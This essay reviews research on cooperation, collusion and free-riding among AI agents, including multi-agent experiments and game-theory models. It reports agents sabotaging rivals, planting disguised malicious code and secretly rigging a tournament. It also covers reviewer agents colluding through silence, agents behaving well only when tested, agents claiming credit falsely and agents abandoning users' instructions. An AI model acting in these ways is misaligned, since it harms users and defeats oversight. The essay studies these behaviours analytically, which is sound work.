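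Contracts sometimes failed too. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody contributed, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. These averages varied a lot between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, which is a serious fault if an agent's first duty is to its principal. In the trust game, most models' proposed contracts made cooperation stable only 50% to 67% of the time.

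The simulation of users switching models is the most encouraging result for this position. Switching drove out the more cooperative models when there was no mechanism, but with repetition, mediation or contracts it favored models that cooperated, so users' self-interest then promoted cooperation. Still, none of the games had more than three players, and in the simulation by Willis and colleagues large groups did far worse than small ones.

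### Agents that can read each other's code

Contracts and mediators need an outside authority, but software agents may be able to make commitments that others can check directly. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds, each with $10,000 to give. Both value a dollar spent on climate change at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If each pays for its own streets, each gets 30,000 units of value. If both give to climate causes, each gets 40,000, but either could get more by switching its money to its own streets.

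Suppose each fund is managed by an AI agent, and the two agents can read each other's programs before acting. The simplest solution is a program that cooperates only if the other program is identical to itself. When both funds use it, they both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting something else, because any change makes the other defect. This solution is fragile, because even a different variable name would break it.

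A more robust program cooperates 1% of the time without simulating the other program. The other 99% of the time, it simulates the other program and copies what that program does. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates it in turn, but at every level there is a 1% chance that the chain stops with "cooperate". Each level above copies that answer, so both programs cooperate. Against a program that always defects, the robust program cooperates only 1% of the time. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the defector would average 1.04, much less than the 3 it could have had by cooperating.

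The programme includes other ideas that suit software better than people. Agents could disarm in stages, each deleting some of its harmful options after checking that the other has done the same. An agent facing an exact copy of itself might cooperate because the copy will presumably make the same choice, though philosophers disagree about whether that is a good reason. An agent that could be inside a simulation run by its partner has a reason to behave well, because the partner may be using the simulation to decide whether to trust it.

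Real agents will usually know much less about each other than this. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) varied how much eight simple programs could learn about their opponents in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation appeared suddenly as the programs learned more. In one setting, every simulated population ended in defection when programs could resolve 47% of their uncertainty about the opponent's identity, and every population cooperated fully at 48%. The researchers also proved that transparency achieves nothing if agents can change their behaviour without changing what others see. This is a problem for commitments that rest on testing, because an agent that recognises a test can behave well during it and defect later.

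Language models can read strategic code fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked models whether each of 239 programs would always cooperate with a cooperative partner over ten rounds, and o4-mini was right 88% of the time even with comments and revealing class names removed. They then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs for repeated games, with instructions to be cooperative, deceptive or simply to maximise payoff. In a simulated population playing the prisoner's dilemma, both the cooperative and the deceptive types could be stable. In a harder game about collecting coins, the payoff-maximisers took over, so readable code made cooperation possible but didn't reliably lead to it.

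### The same rules sustain a cartel

Two sellers can face the same payoffs as in the prisoner's dilemma above. If both keep their prices high they get 3 each, a seller that undercuts the other gets 5, and a price war leaves both with 1. The threat of a permanent price war keeps prices high whenever the chance of competing again is at least 0.5. A contract or a mediator would also keep them high. The calculation leaves out the customers' losses, and the proof by Tewolde and colleagues likewise requires only that the players be better off.

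Tewolde and colleagues concede that cooperation can be harmful when agents disregard the interests of others, and give collusion as an example. Their traveler's dilemma illustrates this, because its "cooperative" outcome is for both sellers to charge the maximum price of $5, for an average payoff of 5. Contracts raised the average payoff from 2.19 to 4.13, which counts as a success under their scoring. The models saw neutral labels for their actions, so the result isn't evidence that they would knowingly fix prices. Conitzer and Oesterheld also note that we generally want firms to compete on price.

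The problem extends to agents that are supposed to check one another's work. If each would gain by reporting the other's misconduct but both would rather that neither did, staying silent is the cooperative outcome of a prisoner's dilemma. Duclaux and colleagues have this case in mind, so they treat the cooperation in their simulations as collusion and suggest limiting what such agents can learn about each other.

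Supporters of changing the rules can reply that the rules can also protect outsiders. In the four-agent game, suppose an outsider loses half a unit for every unit contributed. A rule could require that the outsider be paid that half unit from the pool. This lowers the effective multiplier from 1.6 to 1.1, so full contribution leaves each agent with 11 units instead of 10, and the outsider has no net loss. If the outsider loses a full unit for every unit contributed, compensation lowers the multiplier to 0.6, and the agents have no reason to agree to contribute.

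Compensation is better in one respect than adding the outsider to a collective objective, which would let the agents contribute in the first case and leave the outsider 20 units worse off. But it also makes useful cooperation harder to sustain. With a multiplier of 1.1, the threat of retaliation sustains cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 0.88.

The reply is convincing for contracts and mediators that run on a platform, because the operator can refuse harmful terms or give outsiders a vote. But the operator must know who the outsiders are and how much they lose, and it needs a reason to protect them, which it may lack if the sellers pay its fees. These experiments also provide no direct evidence yet on whether language models would accept terms that protect outsiders or try to get around them, because only the players voted on the terms in CoopEval, and the board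 game of Wyse and colleagues had no third party.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out that regulators as well as agents could inspect readable code, but that the same transparency also helps the agents coordinate, and that restricting it could end useful cooperation along with the harmful kind.

The reply is weakest for repeated interaction, which doesn't need a platform or a written agreement. Two pricing agents that can see each other's past prices and expect to compete again can punish undercutting without a designer's approval.

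## The case for keeping agents independent of one another

A cartel breaks down when a member undercuts the others to win extra sales. Supporters of keeping AI agents independent think the temptation to do this is worth preserving. They consider group loyalty itself dangerous because it removes each member's reason to defect when the group harms outsiders. They believe people are safer when agents compete, check one another and have no common goal.

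Much of the case for independence comes from the paper that founded cooperative AI. Dafoe and colleagues note that competition rewards effort, brings out private information and directs resources to better uses, so cooperation that undermines it can do harm even when everyone taking part gains. Cryptocurrencies and the reputation systems of illegal online markets help criminals deal with each other, and a country that becomes more united can become more dangerous to its rivals. Some cooperative skills can also be used against a partner. An agent that understands what its partner needs can see the partner's weaknesses, and one that can make believable promises can also make believable threats. Dafoe and colleagues still expected broad gains in cooperation to do more good than harm, but supporters of independence are less willing to rely on that.

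### Two sellers and their buyers

Suppose two sellers have no costs and each decides how many units to make. The price is 12 minus their total output. A seller that makes q units while its rival makes r earns

q × (12 − q − r)

which is highest when q = (12 − r) / 2. Sellers acting alone settle at 4 units each, because 4 is the best reply to 4. The price is then 4 and each seller earns 16.

Buyers gain the difference between what each unit is worth to them and its price. The first unit is worth almost 12 to its buyer and the last about 4, so the gain per unit falls steadily from 8 to 0 and adds up to 8 × 8 / 2, or 32. Sellers and buyers together gain 64.

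If both sellers instead have the objective of maximising their joint profit, they cut output to 3 units each, which raises the price to 6 and their earnings to 18 each. The buyers' gain falls to 18.

| What each seller maximises | Units per seller | Price | Each seller earns | Buyers gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own profit | 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| The sellers' joint profit | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 54 |
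| Everyone's gain, buyers included | 6 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

With the joint objective, the sellers earn 4 more in total and the buyers lose 14. The buyers had benefited from the sellers' selfishness, which kept the price down. If its rival makes 3 units, a seller that cares only about its own profit will make 4.5, which lowers the price to 4.5 and earns it 20.25. A seller with the joint objective would not make the extra units, because they would reduce joint profit from 36 to 33.75.

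Partial concern has the same effect. If each seller weights the other's profit half as much as its own, the total falls from 64 to about 59. A weight of one half was just enough to make the four agents in the public goods game contribute, which helped everyone in that game. If the sellers also give the buyers a weight of one half, the total rises to about 69.

The last row of the table has the highest total, which is a point in favour of a collective objective that counts everyone. But the sellers earn nothing in that row, so a seller's principal seems unlikely to choose it. Competition achieves 64 of the possible 72 even when principals only want profit, and adding competitors brings the total closer to 72. Five independent sellers would produce 2 units each, for a total of 70. If the five maximised joint profit instead, they would still produce only 6 units between them, and the total would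 stay at 54.

Larger cartels are also harder for selfish sellers to sustain. Under grim trigger, two sellers can sustain the cartel's output if the chance of another round is at least 0.53, but ten sellers need a chance of at least 0.75. Sellers with a shared objective need no minimum chance, because none of them has a reason to exceed its share, even in the final round.

### Conditions that make collusion difficult

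Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, applies similar reasoning to AI systems far more capable than people. His essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* considers systems that can answer questions better than any human expert but might deceive us to pursue their own goals. We could put the same question to several such systems and have them criticise each other's answers. The usual objection is that they would collude, making a hundred untrustworthy systems no safer than one.

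Drexler replies that collusion is easy under some conditions and hard under others, and that designers can choose the conditions.

| | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that must take part | Few | Many |
| If one agent defects | The rest can carry on | The plan fails |
| Histories and objectives | Similar | Different or opposed |
| Communication | Free | Through limited channels |
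| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | One-off and hard to observe |
| Knowledge of these conditions | Shared | Not shared |

He adds that designers would often want the right-hand column anyway, because varied systems produce better proposals and varied critics catch more mistakes. A fixed model that answers a series of questions with no memory of earlier ones is in effect making one-off decisions.

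The second row matters most for his argument. Suppose a deceptive answer gets through only if all ten critics stay silent, and each critic independently has a 30% chance of exposing it. The deception then survives with probability 0.7^10, or less than 3%, even though each critic alone would usually let it pass. But if the ten critics share an aim that the deception serves, none of them has a reason to expose it.

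This puts Drexler at odds with supporters of changing the rules as well as with supporters of shared objectives. Repeated meetings, visible records, negotiation and readable code make cooperation stable among selfish agents, and nearly all of them fall in his left-hand column. There may be no general answer to which column is better. Colleagues on a software project probably belong on the left, while rival sellers, or an author and its reviewer, probably belong on the right. But the same agents can fill both kinds of role in the same week, which makes them hard to assign to one column.

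A stronger version of the collusion objection is that if every agent would be better off cooperating, agents much cleverer than their designers will look for a way to do it, and the designers must have blocked every way in advance. The agents might not even need to exchange a message. Hammond and colleagues note that the reasoning that could lead exact copies to cooperate may extend to agents that are merely very similar. A seller that reasons like this expects its rival to match whatever output it picks, so it maximises q × (12 − 2q) and produces 3 units. The two sellers together then produce 6 units, the same as a cartel, without a shared objective or a second round. Ten sellers reasoning this way would also produce 6 units in total.

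Drexler's position survives this objection, at least in theory. He needs only some arrangements to work, while the objection holds only if none can, and an agent whose job is to find fault with another's plan has little reason to expect the two to choose alike. But his argument assumes that designers can control what information the systems have. Language models are trained on much of the same text, so they share a good deal of information before they interact. The arithmetic about ten critics also holds only if the critics are independent.

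### Copies that behave alike

Separate agents can have separate goals, never communicate, and still do the same thing. Hammond and colleagues point out that a developer pays to train a model once and can then run it as millions of agents. They add that two agents' decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through communication. Shared training is an obvious candidate for that cause when the agents are copies of the same model.

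In Anthropic's multi-agent experiments, agents sometimes made strikingly similar choices. In one experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started building a computer game at the same moment, and eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When the agents in one group were each told to make something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although these agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

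Agents can conform in this way without cooperating. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on one strategy and then defected at the same time, which reduced everyone's rewards. Anthropic saw a similar problem when it had Claude agents work in parallel on a compiler. The agents did well while each had its own failing test to fix. Once the task became compiling the Linux kernel, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

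In the most extreme case, agents shared a queue to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second. In one run the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. It's unclear how much of this was due to conformity, because the queue is also a social dilemma. An agent that asks more often than the others presumably gets more jobs through, so a varied group of selfish agents might have flooded the queue too. Running the same queue with a mixture of models would help separate the two explanations.

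Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than this, since they will have different contexts and won't all be Claude. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

Agents are better at checking work when they don't all make the same mistakes. If two critics each miss a flaw 20% of the time and one is enough to catch it, an independent pair lets through 4% of flaws, while a pair with identical errors lets through 20%. The effect reverses when both agents have to be right, as when each does half of a job. The independent pair then fails 36% of the time and the identical pair 20%. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) uses this example to explain why shared errors help some teams and hurt others, and Drexler's critics are clearly among the teams they hurt.

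Beaumaster and Schrater also measured how often copies of a language model fail together. Three copies observed a teammate, and each tried to infer something hidden about it, such as which convention it was following in the cooperative card game Hanabi. GPT-5.4-mini misread teammates 32% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 11%. The chance that all three copies misread the same teammate fell much less, from 16% to 9%. If the copies' errors had been independent, the figure for Claude Opus 5.5 would have been 0.15%. When one copy of GPT-5.4-mini was wrong, all three were wrong about half the time. For Claude Opus 5.5 it was roughly four times in five, so a second and third copy caught few of its mistakes.

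Using models from different companies seems to reduce shared errors, but less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlapped more when the models came from the same developer, and also when they were more accurate. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range among human forecasters.

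Shared errors wipe out most of the benefit of voting. Three independent models that are each right 82% of the time should be right about 91% of the time by majority vote. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested voting on deciding how prediction markets had turned out, and the vote gained about one percentage point over a single model. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, show mathematically that, under their model of shared errors, adding voters cannot reduce a majority vote's error rate below a certain minimum. In 174,384 votes from 28 language models, estimates that allowed for shared errors matched the committees' results better than those that assumed independence.

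Part of this overlap has little to do with the models, because some events surprise every forecaster, and in the prediction market test the models often failed together because the evidence they retrieved was incomplete or misleading. These tests don't refute Drexler, since they gave the models the same question and the same aim, whereas he relies on opposed roles. He also lists similarity among the conditions that favour collusion. But they do suggest that his conditions are harder to meet. Counting companies isn't enough to establish that models are independent, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that an audit has to compare how the models behave. It also makes little difference to an outsider whether a reviewer let a problem pass out of loyalty or because it shares the author's blind spot.

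### What independence costs

Agents that stay independent give up whatever they could have gained by working together. In the four-agent game, this loss was 24 units. The 45 agents that searched for software flaws would have lost their shared tools and specialists.

Anthropic's game-building experiment gives some idea of what agents do when joint work is difficult. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had twelve hours to build a fantasy game in a shared code repository. The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files and got in each other's way. In groups of 80, they proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively, but few made it into the finished code. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents managed to share files and still merge their work. All the games were bad, so the experiment doesn't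 show whether sharing files made them better.

Keeping knowledge separate can also lead groups to worse decisions. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts that all four agents knew favored the wrong option, but each agent also had facts that no other agent had, and together these favored the right one. An agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. After discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups of the other models in only 17% to 36%. Designers who follow Drexler and give agents different information should expect some loss of accuracy, and his limits on communication would presumably add to it.

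The other drawback is conflict. In a further experiment, Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to rewrite a program on a shared machine, each in a different new programming language. At first, the copies had no information about one another. Only one could succeed, though nobody had told them to compete.

Copies of every model tested soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and planted malicious code that looked like another agent's work. One Opus 4.8 agent gave its script an innocent name and noted that it should "pretend to be a system health monitor". Each agent was following its own user's instructions throughout, so loyalty to a single principal can evidently be dangerous too.

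How the conflicts ended depended heavily on the model. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and counted a truce when all three agents agreed on a way to stop. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of their episodes. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out, or didn't end within the four-hour limit. In some other episodes, all but one of the agents gave up. Even the more capable models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, sometimes shut out their rivals before making peace. In many truces, the agents apologized, removed the malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

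The fights among older models support Drexler, because they suggest that opposed goals can keep even identical agents from cooperating. But the Mythos 5 agents also had opposed goals, and they reached an agreement almost every time. They could leave each other messages and see what the others had done, two of the conditions Drexler would remove. Repeating the experiment without the messages would test whether limits on communication stop capable agents from cooperating, and perhaps whether they just prolong the fighting.

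Some of the truces created problems of their own. In several episodes the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a tournament and let the fastest version of the program win. In one of these, the agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to let that motive show. The other two agents lost, accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. Only one of the three users could have got what they asked for, but the agents decided among themselves which one it would be.

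## Does a shared objective end free-riding?

In the four-agent public goods game, an agent that maximises the group's total contributes everything, so free-riding disappears. Free-riding is harder to end in many other teams because they lack at least one of three features of this game: the total includes what each agent gives up, every agent knows what a contributed unit is worth, and the best outcome needs all four agents to contribute. An agent may receive the team's reward but bear the burden of its own effort alone. It may care only about the team's result but never find out whether its own work improves that result. Or one agent may be able to do the whole job, so the others can leave it to that agent indefinitely, even though they all want the job done.

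### When agents bear the cost of their own effort

In 1982, the economist Bengt Holmström analysed teams in which members choose how hard to work, nobody can observe their effort, and the members divide whatever the team produces. He proved that if the members receive exactly what the team produces, no way of dividing it makes the efficient level of effort an equilibrium.

Suppose a member who puts in effort e adds e units to the team's output, at a personal cost of e²/2. A little more effort costs e per unit, so each member should increase effort until e reaches 1. A team of four would produce 4 units at a total cost of 2. But if the four split the output equally, each gets back only a quarter of what it adds and stops at 0.25. The team produces 1 unit, and its output minus the cost of effort falls from 2 to about 0.88. Giving one member a larger share would make that member work harder,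 but the others would receive less and so work less. All four would choose the efficient effort of 1 only if each received the entire output.

A human team can't pay out four times what it produces. Holmström's solution was to bring in an outsider who absorbs the difference, for example by keeping the output whenever the team misses its target. Designers of AI agents have an easier solution, because a reward in training is only a number. They can credit all four agents with the full 4 units, which gives each a reason to choose an effort of 1. But a designer who credits each agent with the team's average output, and still deducts the full cost of its effort, recreates the incentives of quarter shares. The theorem also applies again when the reward is money, as when agents with different principals split a fee.

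Another option is to charge the whole team for everyone's effort. *s³* (2026) does this in a method for training teams of language models. The team gets 0 if no agent finds the right answer. If at least one does, the team gets

1 − 0.25 × (share of the team's token allowance used)

A team that succeeds using half its token allowance gets a reward of 0.875. Using another tenth of the allowance would lower this to 0.85, but would still raise the team's expected reward if it increased the chance of success from, say, 60% to 62%. An agent that saves tokens by doing nothing gains no more from the saving than its teammates do. The deduction for token use applies only to successful teams, because otherwise a failing team could get a higher reward by giving up early.

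Private costs also don't always lead to free-riding in practice. In the game where two language model agents can each pay a fee to uncover a danger in the other's task, Malenfant calculates that both are better off if both pay, as long as the fee is below 0.30, but that above 0.15 each does better by skipping its own check and relying on the other's. GPT-5.6 Sol checked in 98.9% of episodes at a fee of 0.15, in 70% at 0.30 and in only 4.4% at 0.40. Claude Opus 4.8 still checked in about 46% of episodes at 0.30. Both models therefore stopped checking near the fee at which it no longer benefited the pair, rather than at the lower fee where free-riding began to pay off, as one would expect from agents aiming at the pair's score.

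### When an agent can't tell whether it helped

Agents can end up idle even when their reward doesn't penalize effort. Suppose each agent in a team adds either 0 or 1 to the team's score, choosing at random while it learns. With 100 teammates doing the same, the score typically lands about 5 above or below its average, which hides the agent's own effect of 1. The number of attempts the agent needs to detect that effect grows roughly in proportion to the number of teammates. Working out how much each agent contributed is called the credit assignment problem, and a shared reward makes it harder.

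A shared reward can lead to what researchers call the lazy agent problem, which Sunehag and colleagues described in 2018. Once one agent in a pair has learned to do something useful, the second agent's experiments mostly get in its way and lower the team's reward, so the second agent learns to do very little. This happens even though neither agent is selfish and both receive the full team reward.

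A difference reward is meant to fix this. Each agent receives the team's score minus the score the team would have had without its contribution. If the team scores 10 with the agent and 9 without it, the agent's difference reward is 1. The agent can't affect the 9, so it can raise its own reward only by raising the team's score, and both rise by the same amount. Most of the variation caused by its teammates appears in both scores and cancels out. This gives designers a second way around Holmström's theorem, which assumes that nobody can observe effort. In a simulation, a designer can run the team again without one agent and see what changes.

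Difference rewards are better as a training signal than as a measure of how much credit each agent deserves. If two agents work on a job worth 1 that either could finish alone, each has a difference reward of 0, because the job would have been done anyway. If the job needs both, each gets 1, for a total of 2, though the job is worth only 1. The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, avoids this mismatch by averaging what an agent adds over every order in which the team could have assembled, which gives each agent 0.5 in both cases.

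Both methods require a lot of computation for language models, since every comparison may mean rerunning a long task. The meaning of "without the agent" is also unclear, because the designer could remove the agent, silence it or replace it with a weaker one.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found lazy agents in a system with two roles. One agent plans and monitors the solution to a maths problem, the other carries out the steps, and both receive the same reward for the final answer. As training went on, the second agent increasingly returned blanks or summarised what the planner had written. To measure the second agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one step at a time and checked how much its predictions for the next step changed. That influence rose slightly at first, then fell towards zero. On one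 benchmark the trained pair scored 74.4%, compared with 75.0% before training.

The cause was that the training method divided the credit for each conversation by its number of turns, to avoid favoring long conversations. If one conversation reached the right answer in two turns and another in four, each turn in the shorter one counted twice as much. Empty replies made conversations shorter, so training reinforced them. In effect, the method penalized taking part, which the researchers had not intended.

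Zhang and colleagues removed the division and gave extra credit to steps that influenced what came next. To avoid rerunning each step, they estimated its influence by averaging over similar steps in other attempts. They also trained the second agent to discard its earlier work and start again when that helped. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score over seven maths benchmarks rose from 52.0% for the lazy pair to 58.4%. A single agent trained alone scored 55.1%, which was better than the lazy pair but worse than the improved one. However, influence is an imperfect measure of contribution, because a confident mistake can also influence the next step.

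More recent evidence suggests that a team can do without individual credit. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as a small organisation in which a lead agent hires up to eight specialists. Every agent got the same credit for the organisation's total reward. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, and the share of runs in which agents reviewed each other's work rose from 40% to 67%. On a set of advanced olympiad proofs, the organisation scored 39.0%, compared with 23.8% for the same model working alone.

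Much of this gain came from using more computation. A single agent with the same number of tokens recovered about four fifths of the gain, but took about three times as long. More important here, the agents did not become idle. Zarov and colleagues also cite work on small neural networks in which a team reward alone matched methods designed for credit assignment.

One team became lazy and the other did not, but each consisted of copies of a single model in different roles, so sharing a model can't explain the difference. The teams differed more in the incentives around the shared reward. Zarov and colleagues gave their organisation a deadline, so idle specialists hurt the team, while the method that Zhang and colleagues examined favoured short conversations. Neither study isolates the effect of these incentives, but the contrast suggests that hidden penalties for effort may do more damage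 than a lack of credit for it.

### Paying for individual contributions

Designers can also add individual rewards to the shared one. *Everyone Contributes!* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that work on a task in turn, each seeing some or all of the earlier work. An agent's reward has four parts: a deduction for the tokens it uses, a bonus that grows with the square of its own score, a share of the team's final score, and a penalty if the team fails. Liang and colleagues proved that when the last three are large enough, the game has exactly one equilibrium, and every agent contributes in it. One of their conditions is that an agent's share of the final score must exceed the deduction for its last bit of effort. The designer can make the shares as large as necessary to meet this condition, which is Holmström's escape again.

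The proof assumes that a language model always produces work of at least minimal quality, so it assumes part of its conclusion. It also relies on an evaluator that can score each agent's work correctly.

That second requirement could be hard to meet with more capable agents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson expects that if developers reward agents according to how much each seems to have contributed, agents will have reasons to claim credit falsely and to hide their work so that others can't take credit for it. They might also free-ride, since looking useful can take less effort than being useful. These are predictions, but if they hold, developers face an awkward choice, because individual rewards give agents a reason to claim false credit, which a purely shared reward avoids.

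### When one worker is enough

Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, published in February, give the most detailed treatment of free-riding among agents with a shared goal. Each agent in their games tries to maximise

shared reward − its own cost

and they measure free-riding by the difference between the costs that two agents pay in equilibrium. If one agent's expected cost is 0.4 and the other's is 0.1, the degree of free-riding is 0.3.

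In the simplest example, two agents each decide whether to work. Both get a reward of 1 if at least one of them works, but an agent that works loses 0.4. A lone worker therefore ends with 0.6 and its partner with 1. If both work, each ends with 0.6, and if neither does, both get nothing. Each agent does best by working only if it expects its partner to stay idle, so it is an equilibrium for either one to work while the other doesn't.

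This kind of free-riding is efficient, because the pair's combined payoff is 1.6 when one agent works and 1.2 when both do. A single principal who owned both agents would want only one to work. Under the cost measure, when a specialist does the demanding part of a job, its teammates count as free-riders, even if the division of labour is sensible. The measure also registers no free-riding when neither agent does anything.

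Free-riding becomes a problem when agents change partners. If two agents that each learned to let a partner do the job are paired together, neither does it. To help agents work with unfamiliar partners, Qu and colleagues propose making each agent averse to strategic risk, meaning the risk that its partner will act differently than expected.

### Preparing for a partner that stops working

An agent that is averse to strategic risk judges a plan by imagining a hostile stand-in for its partner. The stand-in tries to lower the agent's payoff, but pays a penalty for departing from what the partner actually does. The value of the plan is the lowest number the stand-in can reach for

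the agent's expected payoff + (1/τ) × the stand-in's distance from the partner's real strategy

where τ (tau) measures how averse to risk the agent is. When τ is close to 0, the penalty is enormous and the agent takes its partner's behaviour as given. When τ is very large, the agent prepares for the worst. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

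Suppose the partner in the simple game works 90% of the time. A risk-neutral agent values staying idle at 0.9, above the 0.6 it gets for working. With a τ of 3, the value of staying idle falls to about 0.64, which is still above 0.6. With a τ of 4, it falls to about 0.54, so the agent works.

If the partner always worked, however, no τ would make the agent work, because the penalty for assuming anything else would be infinite. Qu and colleagues therefore also give each agent a small bonus for keeping its choices random. Every action then has some chance of occurring, so each agent always faces some risk that its partner won't work.

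With that bonus set to 0.2, as in their example, the game has the following equilibria. The payoffs exclude the bonus.

| τ | First agent works | Second agent works | Nobody works | Combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, with free-riding | 88% | 20% | 9% | 1.38 |
| 0, without free-riding | 56% | 56% | 20% | 1.16 |
| 1 | 61% | 61% | 15% | 1.21 |
| 10 | 79% | 79% | 4% | 1.28 |

The equilibria with free-riding have disappeared by τ = 1. The pair's combined payoff is then lower than in the free-riding equilibrium, because the agents sometimes duplicate each other's work and sometimes both stay idle. At τ = 10, the job goes undone less often than in any other row, but the agents still do a good deal of unnecessary work. Risk aversion makes the job more likely to get done, but the extra work is only worthwhile if partners really are unreliable.

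Qu and colleagues prove a general version for games with two agents, a finite number of actions, and the same costs and rewards for both. For any degree of free-riding δ, there is no equilibrium with more free-riding than δ once

τ > C / δ²

where C depends on the payoffs and on the bonus for randomness. The proof works because very risk-averse agents pay less and less attention to what their partner really does. Both end up solving nearly the same worst-case problem, which has a single best solution, so they behave almost identically.

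The bound is very loose. In the simple game C is about 12.3, so the bound guarantees a degree of free-riding below 0.1 only when τ exceeds 1,200, although free-riding vanishes before τ reaches 1. The theorem is a good reason to expect the effect, but it isn't much help in choosing τ.

### Two robots pushing one object

Risk aversion can also make agents work harder when both are needed. In another example from Qu and colleagues, two robots push an object towards a target that takes 1 unit of force to reach. The shared reward falls with the square of the shortfall, and each robot pays a cost that rises with the square of its own force:

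−½ × (a₁ + a₂ − 1)² − ½ × a₁²

for the robot that supplies a₁. Without risk aversion, each robot supplies 1/3 of the needed force. Two thirds of the force arrives, and each robot's payoff is about −0.111. If each supplied 0.4, both payoffs would rise to −0.100, which is the best they can do together.

Each robot stops too early because it ignores what its push is worth to the other. With risk aversion τ and a randomness bonus of size ε, the average force becomes

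1 / (3 − τε/2)

This equals 1/3 when τ is 0 and 0.4 when τε is 1. As τε approaches 2, each robot supplies nearly half the force and its payoff falls to about −0.125, which is worse than with no risk aversion. All these payoffs leave out a constant loss from random movement. Qu and colleagues prove that more risk aversion always raises the shared reward in a wider class of games like this one, but the robot example shows that it can raise the penalty for effort by even more.

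Whether 1/3 is too little depends on who benefits. The figure of 0.4 comes from counting the shared reward twice, once for each robot, which makes sense if the robots have different principals who both want the object moved. If one company owns both robots, it receives the benefit once and pays for both efforts. Its best choice is exactly 1/3 each, so what looks like free-riding between two principals may be the right amount of effort for a single owner. This agrees with Holmström, since each robot already receives the full reward and bears the burden of its own effort.

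### Tests on games and language models

Qu and colleagues turned the idea into a training method in which each agent practises against a hostile version of its partner. They compared it with ordinary independent training, where each agent learns to raise its own reward.

One test used a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two agents carry onions to a pot and share a reward of 1 for each onion they pick up and 10 for each one they deliver. Each agent loses 0.2 for moving and 2 for a collision. In all 30 runs of ordinary training, one agent learned to avoid moving and let its partner do the work. When agents that had become idle in different runs were paired, they did badly. With a τ of 10, both agents worked, received higher rewards on average, and did about as well with new partners as with the ones they had trained with.

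A delivered onion earns 11 in shared reward, so an agent saves very little by standing still. Pairs in which both agents worked also earned more, so the idleness looks more like a habit that ordinary training failed to correct than a calculated saving. A game of tag supports this interpretation, because ordinary training still produced something like free-riding when two chasers shared a reward for catching a runner and faced no penalty for moving. Risk-averse chasers did slightly worse in training but much better with new partners and a new runner.

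The researchers also paired small language models that had not trained together and had them debate school maths problems for three rounds. A pair got credit only if both models ended with the right answer.

| Qwen models in the pair (parameters) | Ordinary training | Risk-averse training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B and 0.6B | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| 0.5B and 3B | 64.9% | 68.4% |
| 0.5B and 4B | 84.5% | 87.2% |
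| 0.6B and 3B | 57.2% | 61.5% |
| 0.6B and 4B | 71.0% | 84.8% |
| 3B and 4B | 70.6% | 73.2% |

Risk-averse models also did better when paired with an untrained Llama model, by 2 to 8 percentage points. When only one model in a pair had the right answer after the first round, risk-averse pairs more often finished with both right and less often with both wrong.

Because training was expensive, the researchers trained each model only once per method, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The debates also provide little evidence about free-riding, because neither model was penalized for effort and the researchers set the bonus for randomness to zero, where the theorem gives no guarantee. The models did become more resistant to a partner's mistakes, which is valuable but a different problem from free-riding.

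### Nearly aligned agents that do terrible work

Some equilibria are worse than one with an idle partner. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two agents that jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part, and the service is only as good as the worse part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 if its part is worse, or 2 if the parts are equally good. The agents' interests are therefore close to each other's and to those of the service's users.

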